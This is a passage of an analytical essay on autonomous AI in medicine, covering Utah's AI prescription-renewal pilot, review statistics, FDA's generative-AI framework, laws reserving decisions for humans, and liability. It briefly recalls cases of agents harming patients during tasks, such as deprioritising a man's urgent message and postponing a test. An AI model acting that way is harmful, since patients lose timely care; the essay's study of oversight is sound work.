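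In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), Mello criticised the lack of information about how well the system performs and of plans for an independent evaluation, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The volunteer reviewers partly address the second point. She also worried about unclear accountability, which a later section covers, and about patients losing the preventive care they get when they visit a doctor for a renewal. A doctor who sees a man about his blood pressure tablets may notice that he is overdue for a cancer test. If he renews online instead, he may miss the test without anyone having decided to skip it. The limit on renewals without a visit reduces this risk, and how much depends on the number allowed for each drug.

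Delay is risky too, since a man who runs out of apixaban on a Friday and can't reach his clinic until Wednesday could have a stroke before then. In its application, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary-care physicians in at least part of the county. It also pointed out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If they usually do so with a quick click between appointments, the chatbot's questions may reveal problems they would miss.

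Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The published results don't compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones, so they can't support his claim or show that the AI is more dangerous than a hurried clinic. We also don't know whether it helps patients keep taking their drugs. Gerke and her co-authors note that people also stop because of cost, side effects or complicated instructions, and renewing the prescription won't solve those problems.

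The system could handle drugs like apixaban more safely. When a patient has no recent test result, it could renew the drug for 30 days instead of 90, order the test through a physician and escalate the case if no result arrives. The patient wouldn't run out, and someone would check her kidneys while it was still easy to change the dose.

### What can 250 reviews show?

If physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error, the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of staged autonomy gives a highest plausible serious-error rate of about 1.2%, or one in about 83 renewals. At that rate, the chance of finding no serious error in 250 renewals, (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰, is about 5%.

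| Reviews without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% |

Reviewing 250 renewals is more than enough for vitamin C, since a wrong renewal would rarely do serious harm, but too few for a blood thinner. If the AI renewed 10,000 blood thinner prescriptions a year, a 1.2% rate of serious errors would mean 120 of them. Phase two narrows the range of possible error rates considerably, but physicians review those 1,000 renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy.

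These figures hold only if physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only 70%, the true rate could still be about 1.7% after 250 renewals in which they found none. They are most likely to miss errors that depend on facts the chatbot never collected.

The state's signed list sorts the drugs into nine classes, one of which contains apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin. If the state uses these classes as its groups, that class could advance after only 50 renewals of apixaban and 200 of the other four drugs combined. Even if none of those 50 renewals contained an error, apixaban's error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%.

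The pilot is also small, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September. If those are the renewals that count towards the threshold, at most two groups can have reached 250. At that pace, nine groups would need nearly three years to collect 250 each, even if patients' requests were spread evenly. That is about as long as the office can let a pilot run, with two extensions. The state may come under pressure to merge groups or lower the threshold, which would weaken the evidence most for the drugs that patients request least.

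Phase three depends on a small sample too. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 renewals a month and 0.5% contain a serious error, affecting five patients a month. A 5% sample would cover 50 renewals and have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the errors. On average, reviewers would find their first error after four or five months, when the AI would already have made more than 20. Complaints from patients or pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, but a patient who has a bleed may not connect it with a renewal that seemed routine.

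The office now decides separately whether each group of drugs may advance, so Utah can set different requirements for each. It could let the AI renew hay fever tablets after 250 clean reviews, but require several thousand for anticoagulants or permanently require a physician's approval for them.

### The pilots that followed

Utah has approved more pilots without first publishing results from a fully autonomous phase of this one. Legion Health received permission to renew some psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. In one, August AI's system will renew long-term medicines for stable adults and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. In another, Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists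 will review the plans at first.

Nolla Health's AI goes beyond renewals by choosing a new treatment. It examines a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

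Even if a hundred reviews found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, so this is a weaker standard than Doctronic's. But Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which usually clear up when the patient stops using the cream. Starting an acne cream is a bigger clinical step than renewing apixaban, but a mistake with the cream is much easier to undo.

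Mello warned early on that approving one narrow use could soon lead to much wider ones. Utah went from renewals to new prescriptions in nine months. Each new pilot also begins with clinicians checking the AI's work, so the expansion hasn't yet exposed many patients to an unsupervised system. But the state set out to learn what happens when physicians stop checking the AI's decisions before they take effect, and it still has little evidence about that.

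## What do regulators and legislators reserve for humans?

Utah had to waive state rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals before Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. Other laws reserve different acts for humans, such as refusing an insurance claim for treatment or conducting a therapy session. None of the laws in this section requires a human decision on the grounds that a medical step is irreversible. The closest thing to such a rule is one item in a nonbinding discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

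| Rule or proposal | What it reserves, and for whom | What that person must do | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug law | Prescribing, for practitioners licensed by law | Issue the prescription | Yes |
| US exemption for decision support | Nothing, but the software must advise a health professional | Be able to check the basis for the advice | Yes, with revised guidance since January 2026 |
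| FDA discussion paper | Nothing yet | Not settled | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Insurers' medical refusals, for a physician or another competent licensed professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapy, for licensed professionals | Conduct it, and approve any treatment plan an AI drafts | Yes, since August 2025 |
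| H.R. 238, a federal bill | Nothing: it would open prescribing to AI | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of high-risk AI, for people with suitable training and authority | Understand, override and stop the system | For medical devices, from August 2028 |
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Decisions with significant effects, with exceptions | Take a real part in the decision, or review it on request | Yes, since 2018 |

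### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without the FDA's permission. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

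The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. The agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Suppose a program suggests a lower dose of warfarin and shows a doctor the test results, the new antibiotic and the guideline it relied on. She can check all three, so the program may qualify. A program that showed her only "4 mg" wouldn't qualify. An agent that entered the dose itself wouldn't qualify either, because it would be acting as well as advising.

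The exclusion from FDA review relies on the doctor's check instead of the regulator's, but nobody has to show that the doctor makes that check. Showing sources can help a program avoid FDA review, but it can also make the program's errors more convincing, as it did for Chanda's physicians.

Software that counts as a medical device can still work without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The FDA requires evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, which may leave the decision to the software.

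### The FDA's grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA is considering a grid for ranking the risk of each device function. The first axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis, which the table applies to the imaginary warfarin clinic.

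| Position on the first axis | In a warfarin clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Gives information without directing action | Shows the patient's risk of a bleed |
| Directs action | Tells the doctor to cut the dose today |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Enters a new dose while a doctor supervises |
| Acts autonomously | Changes the dose by itself |

The second axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Even software that only gives information can rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the FDA paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

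Autonomous actions also differ in risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting a set of orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke, because a wrong antibiotic rarely does lasting harm, whereas the stroke drug can cause a fatal bleed.

A developer can't lower a product's position just by changing its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA sees directing someone as a matter of degree. An answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it never uses the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. For example, a chat can begin with general facts about insulin and end by telling a patient how much to inject. The FDA is also considering whether to rank software for patients higher than the same software for doctors,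 because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

The FDA also counts failures to act. A tool that decides who needs urgent care could send too few people to hospital or too many, and the agency is considering both errors. The first would include the case of the man with the numb arm whose message an agent left until the next day.

### Where the grid misses irreversibility

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the standard method of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to stop a wrong action, so harm becomes more likely. But lasting harm also depends on whether anyone can correct the error afterwards, and neither axis measures that directly.

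Suppose two agents each make 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and each uncorrected error would do the same permanent harm to a patient. The first agent prescribes tablets, and staff stop 80 of the wrong ones in time, so it permanently harms 20 patients. The second orders single injections that nobody can reverse, so it permanently harms 100. Both agents could still occupy the same place on the grid.

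Reviewers could avoid this by treating permanence as part of severity. The FDA already does so in another rule. Manufacturers must report serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the definition of a serious injury includes permanent damage to the body.

A harder problem is that the second axis covers only wrong outputs. An agent that discloses a genetic result, as in the Huntington's example, may be correct, and its message only gives information. The disclosure could therefore rank low on both axes even though it is irreversible.

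A high rank also doesn't always mean a human should approve the action first. In the earlier stroke example, waiting 30 minutes for a doctor did more harm than letting the agent act at once. The FDA's questions allow for such cases. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the agency asks whether evaluators should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no treatment.

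### Testing whether an agent stops

Axios reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) that the FDA's ideas for testing devices before sale borrow from how medicine assesses clinicians. A developer would first put the finished device through standard tests, then confirm the results on real or realistic cases. The second step wouldn't always require a clinical trial. One alternative is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

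Innolitics lists ten elements that the standard tests might cover. One applies only to agents and includes planning within safe limits, recognising when a tool has failed, and "human checkpoints before irreversible actions". Hall Render and Wilson Sonsini also describe extra tests for agents but don't mention the checkpoints, so that detail comes only from Innolitics' summary of the paper's appendix. The summary doesn't define an irreversible action or specify who should approve one.

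A test like this could show whether an agent stops and asks, but not whether anyone reads the request. An agent might stop correctly before 500 irreversible actions while a doctor approves them all unread. The FDA could test both, because, according to Wilson Sonsini, it also notes that evaluators may sometimes need to assess the human and the AI as a team. A developer could then report how many planted errors the clinicians caught.

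The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because a pre-launch study tests only one version of the software and can't predict every failure. It adds that the change would save money for the companies that are its clients. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

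The tradeoff makes sense for actions that staff can reverse, such as booking visits. But suppose an agent takes 500 irreversible actions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If monitoring takes three months to reveal the problem, 15 patients will already have suffered a mistake that a software update can't undo.

### Comments and next steps

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

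The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output before it affects care, and how qualified that person is. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches enough errors, but a weak reviewer, like the one described earlier, can leave patients slightly worse off. If having any reviewer lowered a product's risk rating, a developer could get easier approval by adding one who made care worse.

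The AMA, the main association of American doctors, has called for oversight based on risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The next section discusses who should be responsible.

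In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) was still reporting on the comments, not a decision. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

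Covington also notes that the grid leaves some questions open, including which software counts as a device and how much evidence each part would require. New legislation may be needed too. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* calls this almost certain, while Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing procedures and only those for monitoring may need new powers.

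### Who may prescribe?

Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. States decide whom to license, and Utah waived its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, but it can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke's question of whether federal law allows the pilot therefore remains open.

As long as a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic can say the physician is the prescriber. In the pilot's later phases, a renewal would reach the pharmacy before any physician had seen it. Utah would then have to argue either that the AI counts as a licensed practitioner or that a physician who hasn't seen the case is the prescriber. A separate question is whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

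Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025. The bill would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The House sent it to a committee that Schweikert's similar 2023 bill never got out of. The new bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

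Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, told MedPage Today that the bill seemed premature because it could cover both very low-risk and very high-risk drugs. The bill doesn't specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. A defender of the bill could reply that the FDA authorises devices for particular uses, so permission to prescribe hay fever tablets wouldn't extend to opioids. But then the FDA would have to decide where a human is necessary, a question it has only begun to raise in its discussion paper.

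### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 1120 prohibits insurers' AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The law limits software's role in refusing requests but doesn't stop it from approving them. This difference makes sense because a wrongly refused or delayed scan can mean the patient misses the chance of early treatment, while a wrongly approved one costs the insurer some money.

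California's law also describes what the reviewer must consider, which makes a signature alone harder to defend. Suppose software approves 900 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 100 to a physician with a suggested refusal. At four minutes each, she would need nearly seven hours to review them. At the 1.2 seconds each that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, she would finish in two minutes and could not plausibly claim to have considered each patient's history. The law sets no minimum time, so someone would have to examine the insurer's logs to find out how long she spent.

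A state's insurance law also doesn't cover everyone with insurance. Many large American employers fund their workers' health plans themselves, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Two patients in the same hospital could therefore have different rights to a human decision.

Illinois reserves a field of care rather than a type of decision. Under its 2025 law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for some supporting tasks, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the professional must review and approve the plan. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

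This rule is easy to understand, and it protects people who may be suicidal from relying on a chatbot that presents itself as a therapist. But it applies equally to a short session on exam nerves and to a crisis. It may also leave someone without care if no therapist is available. Zikry raised the same objection to requiring a doctor for simple treatment.

New York Senate Bill S7263, as introduced, would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm if the chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give, in medicine, law or another licensed field, even if the owner had told users they were talking to a machine. The bill could be read broadly enough to cover a chatbot that explains a blood test, or so narrowly that it covers only one that presents itself as a doctor. Under either reading, liability would not depend on whether the advice led to anything irreversible.

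### Europe's duty to keep AI under supervision

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

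These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the duties wouldn't apply directly, so even the later date is uncertain.

Article 14 does not require a human to approve a medical action before it happens. It requires oversight that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a regulator could conclude that a human must approve each amputation an agent books. But a hospital could argue that it is enough for a trained nurse to monitor the agent live and have a button to stop it.

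The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for irreversible treatment.

Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not protect patients much, since training didn't prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial.

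### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broader right to refuse decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, and stricter conditions apply to health data. A patient who has consented can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

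A request for a human to reconsider an irreversible decision may come too late. Suppose the man with the numb arm had agreed to let an agent sort his messages. He would have a right to make that request, but he wouldn't know the agent had made a decision until it was too late to treat him.

The right may also apply when a human signs the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a medical agent's proposal might count as one if doctors almost always approve the agent's proposals. A patient could then use the hospital's approval logs as evidence that no human had really decided.

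### Proposals written for agents

Existing device rules are designed for narrow products that change little after sale and work under human oversight. In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), Freyer and colleagues argue that these rules don't suit agents that carry out whole workflows. They group their proposals, which Today Headline summarises, by how soon regulators could adopt them.

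In the short term, regulators could decide not to enforce some requirements, or classify certain agents as something other than medical devices. In the medium term, developers could choose an alternative route to market in which regulators adjust the rules using data from real patients. Regulators could move developers that misbehaved back to the ordinary route. In the long term, an agent might go through structured training like a health professional's and gain autonomy only after performing safely.

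Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term route the most realistic. They think regulatory sandboxes like Utah's take too much of regulators' time to work on a large scale, and that without major reform, hospitals probably won't be able to make meaningful use of autonomous agents in the medium term.

The short-term options are the riskiest for irreversible care because they would relax the rules before anyone had much evidence about agents. They make more sense for an agent that drafts letters. Learning from real patients has the same weakness as the FDA's proposed trade, since some patients would suffer permanent harm before regulators could respond. A regulator could use the alternative route for reversible actions and still require a human to approve irreversible ones. The agent could collect evidence on both.

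### Comparing the criteria

Lawmakers may prefer to reserve decisions by subject because such rules are easy to apply. It is easier to tell whether an insurer has refused a claim than whether a harm is severe. But a list of subjects protects patients only from problems legislators anticipated. Illinois's therapy law doesn't cover an agent that schedules kidney dialysis, even though a missed dialysis session can be more dangerous than a bad therapy conversation.

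The FDA's second axis, severity, can apply to any treatment, including one that doesn't exist yet. But it can also lead to requiring approval for the wrong things. For example, the muscle relaxant used in a planned operation has a severe effect, but it soon wears off. Severity matters more for deciding how careful to be than for deciding whether that care must come before the action or can come after it.

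The American exemption depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. That is a useful test for advice, but the result is the same whatever is at stake. A program that shows its reasons could qualify whether it recommends a vitamin or an operation. A doctor might have a stronger incentive to read those reasons before an operation, but the exemption doesn't require her to.

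Irreversibility is the best reason to require approval before an action rather than review afterwards. But it is hard to write into national law, because what counts as irreversible varies between hospitals and includes trivial procedures as well as grave ones. A workable rule would probably combine irreversibility with severity, list a few national examples such as amputation, and require each hospital to add the actions it couldn't reverse itself.

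Even that rule might not cover agents that do administrative work. Hall Render notes that care coordination and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. The agent that kept postponing a man's blood-flow test might not be a medical device, and it didn't deny an insurance claim or provide therapy. The FDA asks how chains of related actions should affect its oversight, but only for agents that count as devices.

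The rules also rarely require evidence that human review works. California's law comes closest, because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum rate for catching errors. General medical licensing laws partly help, since an agent can't lawfully practise surgery by itself, but they are much less specific about how much of a decision a licensed surgeon may leave to software. A surgeon who approved an amputation without reading the case might face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, but only after the operation.

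## Who answers for harm, and could an AI hold a licence?

The possibility of a malpractice claim affects how carefully doctors, hospitals and developers act, even though a claim can't restore an amputated foot. The people who can prevent a harm have less reason to try if the law holds someone else responsible for it.

### How the law divides responsibility

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as buying unsafe equipment or employing too few staff. A patient can sue a manufacturer under product liability law if a product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate.

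When software only advises, these rules tend to direct claims towards the doctor. Suppose a program recommends too much warfarin, the doctor prescribes it and the patient bleeds. The developer can argue that it warned the doctor about the program's limits and that she made the decision. It may also argue that software isn't a "product", a question on which American courts have disagreed. A new European Union directive treats software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts in the EU may also presume a defect when a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

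If an agent changes the dose by itself, the developer can't point to a doctor's decision. Software isn't a legal person, so the patient can't sue the agent and has to find a person or company that was at fault in designing, buying, configuring or supervising it. The agent may also have changed since it was last tested. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy points out that an agent approved in January could work quite differently by July. He says that there isn't yet enough case law to show how courts will decide such claims, but that doctors remain answerable to their licensing boards.

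### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. A doctor who approves an agent's orders could be in a similar position, since she may have to catch a rare error in work she no longer does herself.

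The opposing view is that reviewers read more carefully when they know they will have to answer for mistakes. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that supports this. People made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gives some support to both sides. A self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian whom its software had failed to identify correctly, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had designed a job in which she had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly everything. Holding a reviewer accountable can make her use the control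 she has, but it can't give her time or information that her employer has withheld.

### What mock jurors think

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) suggests how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. The study asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect her in the same way.

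*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. When participants in the brain bleed case learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from about 73% to about 49%.

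These participants read short descriptions and didn't hear lawyers or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims end without a trial. But doctors may conclude from the results that a mistake is less risky for them if they agreed with the AI than if they went against it.

The brain bleed figures give a rough idea of how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a doctor has a 73% chance of losing a lawsuit if she wrongly overrules an agent, and a 50% chance if she wrongly agrees with it. Suppose also that both mistakes do equal harm and are equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. If *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, overruling it lowers her legal risk only when

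0.73(1 − p) < 0.50p

So *p* has to be above about 59%. If wrongly going ahead is 20 times as bad for the patient as wrongly waiting, she should stop the agent whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A doctor who thought the agent had a 30% chance of being wrong would therefore protect herself by approving, even though refusing would protect her patient.

The conflict is weaker for an amputation that can safely wait. A patient who is no worse off after a mistaken one-day delay has no injury to sue over, while one who loses a healthy foot could bring a very large claim. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore make the surgeon more willing to stop the agent. The conflict is strongest for treatments like the clot-dissolving drug for stroke, where withholding the drug can also do permanent harm and the patient's lawyer could show the jury that the agent had recommended it.

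A hospital could make refusal safer for doctors by recording the agent's error rate for that kind of decision and the doctor's reason for refusing. Bernstein's results suggest that jurors would consider the error rate.

### What Doctronic's terms say

Utah's prescribing pilot shows how a company's contract can affect a patient's claim. Doctronic's terms have changed considerably since 2024, and they now treat its free health chatbot differently from the Utah renewal service. The table compares the *Terms of Service* (2024), which predate the pilot, with the *Terms of Service* online in late November 2026.

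| | All services, March 2024 | Free chatbot, November 2026 | Utah renewals, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a doctor-patient relationship? | No | No | Yes, with the named physician |
| Most the company will pay | $1, or the user's last three months of payments if higher | $200, or the last six months of payments if higher | The limits of the relevant insurance |
| Must the user cover claims against the company? | Yes, including for injuries from its advice | Yes, for example after misuse | Only if the user knowingly gave false or incomplete information, or seriously broke the terms |

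Nonalgorithmic reports that critics described harsher terms in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August 2026. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote that the terms denied any doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. But by late June, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* already recognised a doctor-patient relationship for Utah renewals and had replaced the $200 cap with the insurance limits. The critics may have read an earlier version or the clauses about the free chatbot. They were right that the terms required arbitration and capped damages.

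The current terms require patients to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, although small claims can still go to court. Patients can opt out by post within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. A renewal can last 90 days, so the deadline could pass before the drug does any harm.

Patients also give up the right to sue as a group. If an agent repeats one mistake across hundreds of patients, each would have to bring a separate claim and might have to pay their own experts to examine the same software. Arbitration is usually private and doesn't bind later courts, so it would supply little of the case law that Hennessy says is missing.

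The insurance limit is much better for patients than a $200 cap, but the terms don't specify the amount. The limit applies to the company's "aggregate liability", which Doctronic might interpret as its total liability to all patients. Suppose the limit were $1 million and one error did $500,000 of harm to each of ten patients. If they had to share the limit, they would receive $100,000 each on average. The terms don't limit liability where the law forbids it, and American courts often refuse to enforce contracts in which patients give up malpractice claims.

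### Who would answer for a bad renewal?

The 81-year-old woman's clinic never told her that her kidneys were failing. Suppose that, in the pilot's third phase, Doctronic's AI renews her usual dose of apixaban without a doctor's review and she has a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues list five parties who could share responsibility. The table applies their list to her case.

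| Party | What it controlled | Why it might not have to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | What the chatbot asked and which records it could see | She must prove negligence or a defect |
| The named physician | The protocol, if the physician wrote it | The physician never saw her case |
| The state | Whether the pilot ran, and on what conditions | Governments are often immune from lawsuits over such approvals |
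| The pharmacist | Whether to question the renewal | The pharmacist may not have seen her blood test |
| The patient | Her answers | She told the truth, though the others may say she should have asked about her test |

The clinic that never called her would be a sixth. In the later phases, the pharmacist would also be the last professional who could stop a renewal before it reached the patient, and so could become the "nearest human" in Elish's sense.

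TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, who wrote *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. According to Stanford Law School, she told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether the company is responsible in the way a doctor who signs a prescription would be, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

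The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who is the prescriber of record. Patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Each company must also insure itself against harm caused by its AI or set aside its own money to cover such harm. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

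This answers the claim that patients have nobody to sue, and the agreement says twice that it doesn't take away an injured person's legal remedies. But a remedy is hard to use without evidence, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that Doctronic's AI needn't create, keep or provide the medical records that telehealth services normally must. The woman's lawyer would want to know whether the chatbot asked about her kidneys and what she replied. Doctronic's current terms refer to renewal records, so the company may keep them anyway, but a patient's ability to prove her case shouldn't depend on whether it does.

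Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also promises not to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The office says in its public answers that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. A physician could therefore be sued over a renewal without any risk to her licence. It may be fair not to discipline her for a decision she didn't make, but then nobody's licence is at risk when the AI makes a mistake.

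### Licensing the AI itself

Some researchers would fill this gap by licensing the AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, he compares the current situation to American medicine in the early twentieth century, before the profession agreed on national standards for training and licensing. He thinks AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. He also says Utah should have demanded evidence about renewals before the pilot began.

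Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed licensing clinical AI. In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blumenthal and Patel argue for regulating generative AI in medicine more as states regulate clinicians than as the FDA regulates devices.

A licensing test would have to cover the work the AI would do. Doctronic's study of urgent-care consultations shows little about whether its AI can renew a blood thinner safely. A better examination would include patients with missing blood tests, conflicting prescriptions and symptoms they mention only in passing. It would also include people trying to trick the system into renewing a drug. The AI would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while assessors checked its decisions against patients' full records.

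The licence would also have to be much narrower than a doctor's. An American medical licence legally covers most of medicine, and states rely partly on doctors' training and judgement to keep them from attempting procedures they aren't trained for. An AI's licence should instead list the permitted drugs and actions, so that a licence to renew blood pressure tablets wouldn't allow the AI to start a new treatment.

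Utah's agreement already resembles a temporary licence of this kind. It covers one company and one task for a limited period, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. But the state signed it without requiring the kind of examination that Bressman wants.

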